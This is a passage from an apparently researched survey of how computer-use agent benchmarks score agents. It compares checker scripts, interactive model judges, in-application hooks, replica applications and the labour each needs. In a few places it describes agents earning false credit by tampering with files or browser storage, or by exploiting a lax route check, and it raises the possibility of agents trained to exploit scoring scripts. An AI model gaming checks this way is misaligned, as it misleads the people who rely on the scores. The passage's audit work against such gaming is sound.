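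The agent's measured score was 55.9%, or about 202 of the 361 tasks. It had actually completed about 236, or 65.4%, because the scripts wrongly failed 34 runs, about 14% of its correct ones. None of the 202 passes was a false positive, so the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong passes is about 1.5%. But this agent was trying to do the tasks, and one trained to exploit the scripts might find loopholes that it didn't.

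Cui and colleagues give three examples of false negatives:

- An agent had to change the language of the browser Chrome to Korean, and did so with shell commands instead of the settings page. The script failed it.
- An agent had to identify a mountain in a photograph and name the file after it. It saved "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
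- An agent had to add a column to a table with columns A and B. It used column D, and the script looked only in column C.

Reading the application's memory would not have corrected the scores for the second or third run, because the scripts had the right data but accepted too few values. Testing the scripts on a varied set of equivalent runs might have exposed all three faults before release.

### Model judges that can query the machine

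In the same study, one model judge matched the final human labels slightly more often than the handwritten scripts did. The scripts agreed with the labels on about 327 of the 361 runs, or 90.6%. Six judges that could use only the recorded run matched them on 74% to 85%, broadly in line with OpenComputer's judge. Cui and colleagues also built a judge that could inspect earlier screenshots, run shell commands and Python code, and operate the applications. It matched the labels on 92.9% of runs.

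Part of that result comes from the judge's access to the machine. Its agreement with the benchmark's scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5% when it didn't have the tools for interacting with the machine. The judge could also recognise a valid solution that the script's author hadn't anticipated. This suggests that OpenComputer's programs beat its judge partly because they had better evidence, and that a program isn't always the better judge.

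The difference of about two points is too small to rank the interactive judge above the scripts. The judge also used the same model as the agent, so it might share the agent's misunderstandings. A judge that clicks around in an application can change the state it is supposed to inspect. Cui and colleagues recommend running it in an isolated environment with limited permissions. Benchmark builders may find such a judge most useful as a second opinion that flags runs for a person to review.

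### Looking for errors in both directions

Builders tend to loosen their checks if they look only for correct runs that were rejected, and to tighten them if they look only for cheating. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes audits for both problems. A coding agent first writes tests of the scoring code. Two people then independently complete the task, checking that it is solvable and that the scoring covers the main work. Finally, several strong agents attempt the task, and the builders study their runs for unexpected solutions.

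The audit for false credit looks for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked, such as tampering with files, browser storage or a project's metadata. In one example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but the checker looks only at the stops along the way, so an agent could earn credit for a driving route. A near miss with the same stops and the map set to driving would expose this fault, and it is easy to construct once somebody has thought of it.

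In the opposite audit, the builders look for acceptable work that loses points, such as for harmless differences in formatting. If the range of valid answers is limited, they make the check more flexible or give a model a narrow question to answer. Otherwise, they make the instruction more specific or remove the task. The last two options protect the scores but gradually remove open-ended work from the benchmark.

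### The missing test of hooks

None of these studies measures the accuracy of hooks. Yan and colleagues report no comparison of MCPWorld's hooks with human verdicts, screenshot judges or any other checker, and no later study appears to have made one.

Software testing offers indirect evidence. An "oracle" is whatever decides whether a program behaved correctly, and testers have long studied how much an oracle should observe. In *Designing and Comparing Automated Test Oracles for GUI-Based Software Applications* (2007), Qing Xie and Atif Memon compared six oracles on four programs with graphical interfaces. The oracles differed in how much of the interface's state they checked and whether they checked it after every event or only at the end.

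Tests found far fewer faults when the oracle checked little. In many cases, one thorough check at the end was the most efficient option. But some tests revealed a fault only if the oracle ran during a brief period in the middle. This fits the earlier suggestion to use final-state checks for some things and event checks for others. However, the oracles read only the properties of buttons, menus and other interface elements, not the rest of the program's memory.

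Matt Staats, Gregory Gay and Mats Heimdahl addressed the question more directly in *Automated Oracle Creation Support* (2012). They planted faults in four industrial systems, ranked the systems' variables by how well each one exposed the faults, and monitored the highest-ranked ones. In the best case, this found more than twice as many faults as the usual practice of monitoring mainly outputs. A fault can corrupt an internal value without affecting the output during the test, so monitoring a well-chosen internal variable can reveal it sooner. The benefit came from choosing the right variables, which is also the hard part of placing a hook.

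These results don't transfer directly to agents. In the software-testing experiments, the input is fixed and the expected values are known, so a departure from them indicates a fault. An agent may depart from the expected path and still do the task correctly. Monitoring more internal values should therefore help a checker catch wrong runs, but it may also make the checker fail more correct ones, and the experiments measured only the benefit.

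A direct test would be feasible. People could grade a sample of MCPWorld runs without seeing any verdicts, and the builders could then compare those grades with the verdicts from the hooks, a final state query and a screenshot judge on the same runs. If a hook-based checker passed 59 correct runs without a false negative, the 95% upper bound on its false-negative rate would be just under 5%. Passing 149 would bring the bound below 2%. The test should include that many correct runs from each kind of agent, because a hook that wrongly fails only agents that call functions could look accurate in a pooled sample. It would also need a similar number of incorrect runs to measure false positives. Finding enough runs shouldn't be hard, since MCPWorld's hybrid agent alone was scored as completing 151 of the 201 tasks.

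## Comparing agents that click with agents that call programs

A checker that reads an application's state can apply the same test to an agent that clicks and to one that calls programs. This makes the scoring fairer, but the comparison may still be unfair if the agents have different tools, time limits or permissions, since these can affect scores more than the choice between clicking and calling programs.

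### What makes a verdict neutral

Suppose a checker's verdict V depends only on s, the state in which an agent leaves the application. Then for any two agents,

if s₁ = s₂, then V(s₁) = V(s₂)

A check of Anki's final state gives two agents the same verdict if they leave the same decks, whether they used the screen, MCP functions, a shell or a mixture. Yan and colleagues claim that MCPWorld is fair for this reason. A check that looks for an event can also be neutral, as long as every route to the goal triggers that event.

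Many checks depend on more than the application's state. Matching an agent's clicks against a recording favours agents that click. A screenshot judge also favours them, because an agent that works through commands leaves less evidence on the screen. Wei and colleagues found that their screenshot judge fell further behind the program checks in applications that rely heavily on a terminal, and with agents that mix interfaces.

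Other checks favour agents that call programs. *PhoneHarness* (2026) describes a benchmark for phone agents that can tap the screen, run commands or call tools. The benchmark doesn't specify which of these to use, but some of its checks test whether the agent called a required tool. An agent that got the same result by tapping would fail such a check. Scoring by key steps can penalise an agent's choice of route in the same way.

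Even a check that reads only the state can be biased, because different kinds of agent tend to leave different states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, describe a problem with default names. The application usually names an object that an agent adds through a menu, but a command-line agent may have to choose the name itself. Suppose a drawing program calls its first new layer "Layer 1", and the checker looks for that name. The clicking agent passes because the program named the layer, while the command-line agent may create an equally good layer called "background" and fail.

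Zhou and colleagues count these failures as agent errors, but the checker is arguably at fault if the instruction never mentioned a name. The problem seems uncommon in their benchmark, since they attributed 75 of 80 sampled command-line failures to gaps and faults in the available commands. Builders can avoid it by stating the name in the instruction or by having the checker identify the object from its other properties.

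The score can also depend on whether the checker reads the saved file or the running application's memory. A shell agent may edit a document's file while the application still holds the old version in memory, so a query to the application would miss the edit. If a clicking agent changes the document without saving, the change is missing from the file instead. A benchmark builder who wants to compare the two has to decide which copy counts and tell both agents.

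### MCPWorld's three sets of tools

Yan and colleagues ran the first experiment that used checks inside the applications to compare agents that click with agents that call programs. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, three sets of tools. One let it use the screen, one gave it MCP functions, and the hybrid set combined the two. The agent framework, the 201 tasks and the limit of 300 seconds per attempt were the same for all three.

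The agent completed 70.65% of tasks with the screen tools, 53.23% with the MCP tools and 75.12% with the hybrid set. These figures suggest that MCP functions are a poor substitute for the screen. The hybrid set's higher score also suggests that they are a useful addition to it, but this evidence is much weaker than it looks, partly because all three sets of tools also included a shell.

The "GUI-only" agent could run any command and edit files directly, so it didn't have to click at all. The main "MCP-only" run had a shell too, although the paper's description of the experiment says that the agent could use only MCP tools. An appendix reports what happened when Yan and colleagues took the shell away:

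| Tools | Tasks completed with a shell | Tasks completed without a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 142 of 201 (70.65%) | 134 of 200 (67.00%) |
| MCP functions | 107 of 201 (53.23%) | 86 of 200 (43.00%) |
| Screen and MCP functions | 151 of 201 (75.12%) | 131 of 200 (65.50%) |

The counts here are the whole numbers that match the paper's percentages. The percentages for runs without a shell fit 200 tasks rather than 201, apparently because one easy task is missing.

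The hybrid agent leads the screen agent by nine tasks with a shell but trails it by three without one. Adding MCP functions to the screen shows no benefit in the version without a shell, which isolates those two interfaces, although the main result alone would suggest that it helps.

#### How much of the lead is luck

Neither difference is large enough to settle the matter. If the two sets of results were independent samples of n tasks, the standard error of the difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ would be

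standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The standard error of the difference between the hybrid and screen agents with a shell is about 4.4 percentage points. The hybrid agent leads by 4.5 points, or about one standard error, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Without a shell, the screen agent leads by 1.5 points, or about a third of a standard error. But its 17.4-point lead over the MCP agent in the main experiment is more than three standard errors.

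The samples weren't really independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more informative. The totals would be the same whether the hybrid agent completed nine tasks that the screen agent failed and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 21. Luck would be an unlikely explanation for the first result, but the second would be unremarkable. The agents also attempted each task three times, but the published rates match whole numbers of tasks, so it isn't clear how Yan and colleagues combined the attempts.

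The time limit could account for the hybrid agent's whole lead. Timeouts caused 11 of the screen agent's 59 failures but only one of the hybrid agent's. If the screen agent had completed all 11 with more time, its total would have been 153, two more than the hybrid agent's. It probably wouldn't have completed all of them, but the limit affects the comparison. A time limit can be reasonable because users care about speed, but it means the score measures speed as well as ability.

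#### What counts as a hard task

Yan and colleagues also argue that MCP makes agents more robust on complex tasks. Between the easy and hard tasks, success fell by about 55 percentage points for the screen agent, 39 for the hybrid agent and 23 for the MCP agent. But the benchmark measures difficulty by the number of steps a person needs in the graphical interface, so a task that takes twenty clicks counts as hard even if one function call can do it. The screen agent is therefore likely to struggle most on the hard tasks.

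Shell access also affects which agent does better. With a shell, the MCP agent completed 18 of the 45 hard tasks and the screen agent completed 16. Without one, the MCP agent completed 12 and the screen agent completed 15. The hybrid agent fell from 23 to 13 when it lost the shell. Its success on hard tasks seems to have come largely from combining MCP functions with shell commands, though this reading is tentative because there were only 45 tasks.

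### When the score measures the tools

Missing functions caused 48.42% of the MCP agent's failures. In these cases, the application's MCP server (the program that offers the functions) lacked a function that the task required. Yan and colleagues mostly used existing servers, many built by volunteers, and these varied in how much of each application they covered.

The percentages imply 46 such failures among the 95 classified. Without those 46 tasks, the MCP agent completed 107 of 155, or 69%, close to the screen agent's overall rate. This shows how much of the gap could come from the applications, but it isn't a fair estimate of how the two agents would compare with complete servers, because the screen agent's success rate on the same 155 tasks may differ from its average.

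Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. The missing functions should count for someone deciding how to automate Anki today, who will run into them, but not for someone deciding whether a model is better at clicking or calling functions.

#### A comparison on tasks suited to both

In 2026, Wei and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing tasks that a command-line agent could plausibly do. They removed applications they considered unsuitable for a terminal, which left 343 tasks in 14 of OpenComputer's 33 applications. The command-line agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It could run shell commands, write Python scripts and use CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for controlling desktop applications.

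| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screen | 75.2% | 288 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen | 73.0% | 622 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, command line | 67.2% | 141 seconds |

The two Claude results are the most useful comparison because both agents use the same model. The screen agent completed 5.8 percentage points more tasks, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. The command-line agent took less than a quarter of the time. Under MCPWorld's 300-second limit, the screen agent would have had to finish in less than half its average time.

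The selection should have favoured the command line, since it removed the applications where commands would have been least useful, but the screen agent still did better. The remaining tasks were also easier for screen agents, as Claude's success rate with the screen was lower on the full benchmark, at 64.4%. The result therefore applies only to work that suits both methods. It can't show how often a user would meet a task that only one of them can do.

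#### The same tasks with stricter rules

Zhou and colleagues ran the closest thing so far to a controlled comparison. They adapted OpenComputer tasks into a set of 440 tasks across 18 applications, and gave both kinds of agent the same goals, starting states and final-state checks. They also rewrote instructions that specified which menus to use so that they described only the result.

The screen agents were not allowed to use a shell. The command-line agents were allowed to change the result only through CLI-Anything's commands, not by editing the output file directly. These rules were in the agents' prompts, so the comparison relied on the agents obeying them.

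The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of tasks. The best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, completed 48.2%. That comparison understates the difference because the command-line agent used a newer model. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% through commands. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% through the screen and 24.3% through commands, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49.1% and 25.2%.

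The commands themselves explain much of this. Zhou and colleagues found that the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the benchmark's individual checks. They then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands until they covered every check. With the repaired set, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, above the best screen agent's.

The command line won with an unfair advantage, because the repairs used information from the checkers. A developer building commands for ordinary users wouldn't know which details a benchmark would inspect. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat 69.3% as an upper bound rather than a result users should expect. Better commands also didn't help on web tasks, where success stayed at 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for the best screen agent.

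The rules about files may matter as much as the commands. In the OpenComputer comparison, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write scripts and edit files, it completed 67.2% of tasks from the command line, compared with 25.2% under the stricter rules. The tasks also differed, and its success rate using the screen fell too, from 73.0% to 49.1%, but its command-line rate fell much more. The term "command-line agent" evidently covers systems with very different abilities.

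The stricter rules make it clearer what is being tested, because an unrestricted agent could succeed either by operating the application or by bypassing it, and the final state often won't show which. Zhou and colleagues impose the restrictions to separate these cases, and they acknowledge that their results don't show how well an unrestricted agent would do.

Their results also vary widely with the type of work. GPT-5.5's success rate with the original commands ranged from 9.8% in a graphics debugger to 100% in a game editor. One draw.io task required a four-page diagram with named pages and labelled shapes. All the command-line agents succeeded by creating the objects directly, while the screen agents failed, some because they ran out of steps. In an Audacity task, all the screen agents added four chapter labels to an audio file, but the available commands couldn't reliably create the labels.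 A benchmark with more diagrams and fewer audio projects could therefore rank the two kinds of agent differently.

#### Tools made from the tasks

A set of tools can also fit a benchmark too well. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *OSWorld-MCP* that comparing agents that have tools with agents that only click is unfair. They therefore ran each model on the same 361 OSWorld tasks with and without a shared set of 158 MCP tools, and averaged three runs.

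Some of these tools came from code that OpenAI's o3 model wrote for every task in the benchmark. Of these solutions, 72 working ones were turned into tools, and another 192 tools came from existing servers. Reviewers then removed duplicates and tools that were too specific to one task. This filtering reduces the bias, but the benchmark's tasks still shaped part of the set. MCPWorld's tools, by contrast, lacked some functions that its tasks needed.

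With a limit of 50 steps, the tools raised Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate from 40.1% to 43.3% and o3's from 12.8% to 25.2%. The limit favours tools. For example, installing a VS Code extension takes at least four steps on the screen but only one tool call. With a limit of 15 steps, Claude's gain was 5.1 percentage points instead of 3.2, as one would expect if tools help partly by saving steps.

An agent can score badly because its list of tools is too long, as well as because a function is missing. The benchmark normally shows an agent only the tools relevant to the current application. When Jia and colleagues offered Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its success rate with 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

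### Agents that use more than one interface

Giving an agent a second interface can lower its score, because agents often use it badly instead of ignoring it. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) added a command line to four existing screen agents and found that their OSWorld scores fell by 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 38.8% to 18.4%.

They then trained two versions of the smaller model, one using only the screen and one using both interfaces, with comparable demonstrations and identical practice tasks. The screen version reached 50.4%, and the mixed version reached 53.6% in fewer steps. After training, the mixed version no longer does worse than the screen version, but its 3.2-point lead is less than one standard error by the earlier formula. The improvement from training is much larger than the difference between the interfaces.

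Differences in training complicate the interpretation of every experiment that swaps one set of tools for another. A model may click well because its developer trained it to click, and use commands badly because it has rarely seen them used alongside a screen. The experiment measures the model's current skill with each interface, which is useful to a buyer but is weak evidence about which interface is better in principle.

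#### StateAct

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, July 2026) applies the idea of reading an application's state to the agent. The system's main agent uses code to find where an application keeps its data and to read or change the files, databases or web-page structure directly. For example, a spreadsheet agent of this kind can read the formula in a cell, whereas a screenshot might show only the result.

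When code can't do the job, the main agent hands the work to a specialist that clicks. It needed this specialist on 28 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. On that benchmark, the system raised Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate from 20.6% to 26.9% and its average partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%. The cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80.

The saving is impressive. The gain in completed tasks is plausible but uncertain, because with 108 tasks, 6.3 points is only about 1.1 standard errors. StateAct also differs from the comparison agent in more than its access to data, since it keeps a written plan, delegates parts of the task and has a separate agent inspect the result before it stops. In tests that removed one feature at a time, the completion rate fell to 23.1% without the final inspection, 21.3% without plan and memory management, and 18.5% when the main agent controlled the screen itself.

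A version of StateAct with only a shell completed 15.7% of tasks and had a partial score of 45.9%, below the agent that worked from screenshots. That version also lacked the specialists and the final inspection, so its lower scores can't be attributed to the shell alone. On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, full StateAct made little difference, completing 78.4% of tasks, against 77.3% without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that direct access to data helps most on long tasks, where small misreadings of the screen accumulate.

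In the final inspection, the inspecting agent looked at the saved data without seeing the main agent's account of its work, but it still accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It could notice a missing file or an unsaved change, but it usually missed wrong values because it misread the source in the same way as the main agent or followed the same faulty reasoning. A benchmark's checker does better when it also has the correct answer, because access to the data doesn't provide it.

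When an agent and a checker use the same state, the benchmark must keep the checker's verdict independent of the agent.

### Comparing scores from different benchmarks

A neutral checker lets builders compare agents on the same benchmark, but it doesn't make scores from different benchmarks comparable, even if both benchmarks read application state. The table shows how much scores can differ between benchmarks, using results that Wei and colleagues collected from OSWorld-Verified and their own measurements on OpenComputer.

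| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 scores less than 7 percentage points lower on OpenComputer than on the first benchmark, while GUI-OWL scores more than 46 points lower. GUI-OWL leads Qwen-3.5-9B by 10.5 points on the first benchmark but trails it on OpenComputer. If OpenComputer were simply harder, all the scores would fall but the models would stay in roughly the same order. Checker errors of the size found in either benchmark couldn't explain GUI-OWL's drop.

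Wei and colleagues attribute the falls in score to poor generalisation, meaning that some models handle OSWorld's applications much better than unfamiliar ones. This probably explains much of the difference, since OpenComputer covers 33 applications and OSWorld only nine. But the OSWorld-Verified figures are published scores rather than new runs under the same conditions, so differences in set-up may also contribute.

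Those differences can be large even when the model and benchmark stay the same. *OSWORLD 2.0* cites a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, while Yang and colleagues report 77.3% for the same model with their reference set-up and 78.4% with StateAct. The gap of about 6 points between the first two scores is larger than the improvement from StateAct, so a developer who compared 78.4% with 83.5% would wrongly conclude that StateAct made the model worse.

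Scores on the same benchmark may also come from different kinds of agent. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives OSWorld-Verified results for an agent that mixes screen actions with commands and can perform several actions in one step. Its score should be compared with those of other mixed agents, and within a 50-step limit it could do more than an agent that makes one click per step. Chen and colleagues sensibly list each agent's available interfaces next to its score.

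Yan and colleagues similarly advise anyone comparing benchmarks to check whether the agents had a shell. Success rates on their own benchmark, MCPWorld, were much higher than on earlier benchmarks, which they attribute partly to the shell and partly to the mostly everyday tasks.

The software around the model can change which model scores higher. *WeaveBench* (2026) is a benchmark of long tasks that combine screen and command-line work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its official results for two models in two coding tools. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 41.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14.9%. In Codex, GPT-5.5 completed 35.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.2%. Each model did far better in its own developer's tool, so a leaderboard that used only one tool would give a misleading ranking.

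Permissions can also affect scores. Ma and colleagues report that their system succeeded on 80.7% of WeaveBench tasks, nearly double the best official result. But their agent ran with full administrator rights, while the agents in the official results used an ordinary account. They therefore treat the official scores only as reference points and measure their improvement against their own run of the same model without the new system, which completed 51.8% of tasks.

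## Counting the labour and the applications left out

A benchmark that covers a wide range of work needs many applications, and each takes labour to set up for scoring. The choice of checker affects how much labour is needed and which applications a builder can include.

### The work behind an application and a task

Once per application, builders obtain or compile the program, install it in a virtual machine or container, find out where it keeps its state, and choose a way to read it. Every task then needs an instruction, starting data, a signal that marks success, a check, and a test of that check.

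*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) splits set-up into three scripts. One installs the program, one adds realistic data and settings, and one prepares the starting point for a particular task. All the tasks in an application share the first two. Even so, Aggarwal and colleagues say that setting up an application often takes weeks of expert effort. Much of that effort goes into data, such as annotated CT scans for a radiology program or a history of transactions for accounting software.

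In OSWorld, checks seem easier to reuse than starting states. Its 369 tasks share 134 evaluation functions but need 302 different starting states.

To write hooks, an annotator also has to search the application's source code. MCPWorld's applications range from about 280,000 lines of code (Anki) to 6.1 million (FreeCAD). The annotator reads only a small part of that, but has to find the right part again for most new kinds of task.

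### Published hours

OSWorld has the most detailed account of the labour. Xie and colleagues report that nine computer science students spent about 1,800 person-hours over three months: 650 on tasks in a single application, 750 on tasks that span several, and 400 on double-checking. Excluding double-checking, each single-application task took an average of about 2.4 hours and each multi-application task about 7.4. These averages slightly understate the work of creating a task from scratch, because 84 of the tasks came from existing benchmarks.

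Xie and colleagues also estimate that designing a task's starting state took one hour and designing its check took two. At that rate, the checks took about 740 hours, so avoiding that work would have saved only 41% of the total labour.

The newest figure is higher. Shen and colleagues report that 30 graduate students spent about 2,400 hours annotating the 300 tasks in OS-Omni and 400 double-checking them. These tasks take a person an average of 67.5 steps, compared with 15 in OSWorld. It isn't clear whether the hours include writing the benchmark's 18 custom applications.

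Grading runs by hand can take more labour than writing checks. *OSWorld-Pro* reports over 5,000 person-hours for 67,264 labels on agents' steps. Those labels describe particular runs, so a new agent would need new ones, whereas a checker can score any number of later runs. *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge computer-use agents, needed roughly 800 hours from six annotators and three senior reviewers to produce trusted verdicts to compare the judges with.

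| Benchmark | Work counted | Person-hours | Tasks | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Building and checking tasks | About 1,800 | 369 | 4.9 |
| OS-Omni | Building and checking tasks | About 2,800 | 300 | 9.3 |
| OSWorld-Pro | Labelling agents' steps | Over 5,000 | 305 | Over 16 |
| MCPWorld | Building tasks and hooks | Not published | 201 | Unknown |
| OpenComputer | Building tasks and checks, mostly by AI | Not published | 1,000 | Unknown |

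MCPWorld does not report the hours spent building its tasks, which would show how much labour hooks require. Yan and colleagues say that 12 of the authors created and annotated the tasks, and that two other designers cross-checked each one. At OSWorld's average rate, the 201 tasks would have taken about 980 hours. Finding and testing hooks probably raised the total, although language models helped with the search.

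The hours spent building a benchmark can also understate the total labour. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that a later repair of OSWorld took about ten people roughly two months. If they worked half-time, that was about 1,600 hours, nearly as many as it took to build the benchmark. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined."

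### What a demand for source code excludes

A benchmark that requires source code can't include Microsoft Office, Photoshop, or business systems from SAP, Salesforce and Workday. It also excludes most hospital record software. *Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole et al., 2026) cites a finding that three developers supply the record systems of more than 80% of US non-federal acute care hospitals.

Of MCPWorld's 201 tasks, 112 are in OBS Studio, FreeCAD, QGIS, VS Code and Blender, which are mainly tools for media production, engineering, mapping and programming. None of its ten applications is a spreadsheet, a word processor or an accounting program. The need for source code can't explain all of these gaps, since LibreOffice is open source. Yan and colleagues also looked for applications that already had an MCP server, which narrowed the choice further.

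They accept that the restriction limits the benchmark's breadth, but say it is deliberate and allows more robust and detailed evaluation. That doesn't make the results representative of office work. A high score in ten open-source programs is weak evidence that an agent could handle a dental practice's billing system.

#### How much software is out of reach

Source code is only one barrier. Aggarwal and colleagues used a language model with web search to list about 16,600 programs that people use in roughly 900 US occupations. They then estimated the economic activity associated with each program:

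value of program = sum over occupations of (GDP × computer share × category share × program share)

The computer share is the part of the occupation's work that involves computers. The category share is the part of that computer work done with one type of software, such as spreadsheets, and the program share is the part of that category's work done in one program. The computer share comes from surveys, but a language model estimated the other two, so the values are rough.

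About 3,400 of the programs, or a fifth, met the conditions for use in an isolated test environment. A program had to run without an online account, be free to use, have a graphical interface and need no hardware that the team couldn't simulate. Requiring source code would restrict the set further, because some free programs are closed-source.

When an important program failed these conditions, Aggarwal and colleagues substituted the closest usable one in the same category. This preserves the kind of work, but assumes that an agent's success with the substitute helps predict its success with the original.

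OS-Omni gives a reason for caution. Its annotators tried to match difficulty across operating systems by comparing how many steps a person needs, and Shen and colleagues then ran the same models on each system.

| Tasks completed | Linux | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 58.3% | 39.6% |

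All three models beat people on Linux and trailed them on Windows and macOS. Each figure comes from only 48 tasks and the applications differ between operating systems, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. MCPWorld runs entirely on Linux, as open-source desktop benchmarks often do, so its scores may overstate how well agents would work on an ordinary office computer.

### Reading closed applications from outside

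LegacyWorld's before-and-after comparisons work on the original software. Depending on the task, Reintjes and colleagues compare files, database rows or open windows in a fresh Windows virtual machine.

Checking a program's stored data doesn't require its source code, but the data must be readable. The dental program DSWin keeps patient records in PATIENT.DBF, which uses a long-established database format that many tools can read. If the vendor had encrypted the file, the builder would have needed another source of evidence.

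Only four of the 28 workflows have a database comparison as their main check, and all four are in DSWin. Nine rely mainly on something the agent returns, such as a record number. For example, when the agent has to register a patient in the clinical program Open Clinic, the main check is on the record number it returns. This is a reasonable way to confirm that the agent found the right record, but it is weaker evidence that every field is correct.

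The method requires less code reading, but it needs people who know the work. Specialists from healthcare, administration and business helped choose the workflows and reviewed 18 of them. Where possible, the team checked these against systems in use. Builders also need a legal copy of each program. Even OSWorld's Windows tasks require users to activate their own copy of Windows.

WorkArena's checkers read records through ServiceNow, the vendor's own platform, so one connection can support many tasks and each new task takes little extra work. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, WorkArena++, with 682 tasks on the same platform. However, all the tasks test one company's product. The vendor also decides what its interface exposes, and the builder can't freeze a hosted service the way a virtual machine freezes a desktop program.

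### When the application is a copy

Many builders avoid the access problem by writing replacement applications. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses 31 self-hosted web services, including stand-ins for email, banking and team chat. Its builders can set the starting records and inspect the final ones, and they avoid the changing layouts and robot-blocking of live sites. They can also deliver a new email during a task to test whether the agent notices.

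Cristescu and colleagues at the automation company UiPath wrote imitations of parts of Salesforce, SAP, Workday and the expense system Concur. Each imitation keeps its state in one object that the checker can read. To check a leave request, for example, the checker looks for the right dates in the list of submitted requests. The researchers don't need to search for a signal that the task was done, because they built one into each application.

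OS-Omni's custom applications also record important events, such as a submitted transfer or a posted review, so a checker can detect an agent that sent the same transfer twice. These records provide much of the information a hook would, without instrumenting anyone else's program. The applications use a fixed date, so a payment scheduled for "tomorrow" has the same status in every run.

Building copies of applications also takes work. Cristescu and colleagues report 2,000 to 4,000 lines of code per application, plus 100 to 300 per task. Ten such applications with ten tasks each would need 30,000 to 70,000 lines.

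#### What the score measures

A copy of an application makes the checker's evidence more reliable but the task less like the original. Even the largest UI-CUBE imitation is about one-seventieth the size of Anki, the smallest program in MCPWorld. Cristescu and colleagues say they reproduced key workflows rather than whole applications. An agent working in a copy therefore meets fewer menus, settings and error messages, and has fewer ways to go wrong.

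Copies can also distort the comparison between kinds of agent. Companies that use Salesforce can connect software to its programming interface, but an agent working in a copy of Salesforce can do so only if the builder copied that interface too. Otherwise, the benchmark tests clicking even if real users would automate the job another way.

Shen and colleagues had a second annotator review each task, and they ran both correct solutions and examples of failure. Those tests can show that a transfer task in OpenBank, their banking application, is solvable and that its checker works, but not that OpenBank behaves like a real bank's website.

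#### Fidelity tests

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of resemblance. Their system, Trace2World, rebuilt 50 phone apps from 1,570 recordings of people's actions. They compared ten of the copies with the original apps on 200 recorded workflows, checking whether the workflow could reach its end, the screens matched, the stored state matched, each action had the right effect, the outcome was right, and the data was right.

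Trace2World's copies passed all six checks on 91.1% of workflows. The best competing method's copies passed all six on 59.8%, but reached the end of the workflow 94.8% of the time. A builder who tested only whether the task could be finished would have missed most of the differences.

A language model made these comparisons. People who relabelled 1,200 of the same cases without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 90.2%, so the fidelity figure is approximate. The failure rate of about 9% is larger than the 6% of tasks on which OpenComputer's checks disagreed with people. Some of the differences wouldn't change an agent's score, but faults in a copy could matter as much as faults in a checker.

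The test covers only workflows that somebody recorded. In these copies, a button whose behaviour the recordings don't support stays on the screen but does nothing. An agent that tries a valid shortcut through that button would get stuck, while one that follows the recorded route would succeed. The application can therefore make the score depend on the agent's route, a dependence that state checks are supposed to remove.

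Wang and colleagues also found that an agent trained in the copies improved by 16.3 percentage points on 100 tasks on real phones, which was 94.0% of its gain in the copies. When the builders' own tests replaced the comparison with the recordings, only 54.7% of the gain carried over, so independent fidelity tests evidently matter for training. For a benchmark, it would be more useful to run several agents on both the copies and the originals and compare their rankings.

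The system Maheshwari and colleagues released in December 2026 needs less evidence, only one to ten screen recordings. Public tutorials often include such recordings for software that researchers can't obtain. AI agents extract the screens, rebuild the interface and write tasks with checks. Other agents compare the copy with the recordings and submit wrong answers to test the checks.

With Claude Opus 5.5, Screen2Bench won 71 of 72 comparisons against the same model working without it, and tied the other. These results show that it builds better copies than an unaided coding agent, but not that the copies are close to the originals. The three healthcare applications in the recordings were simulations, so the test doesn't show how well the method copies a commercial hospital system.

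A recording also reveals little about rules that nobody triggered. If the user always enters a valid insurance number, the recording can't show what the program does with an invalid one. Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge that passing all their checks doesn't guarantee fidelity in behaviour the recordings don't show.

### What AI-written checkers changed

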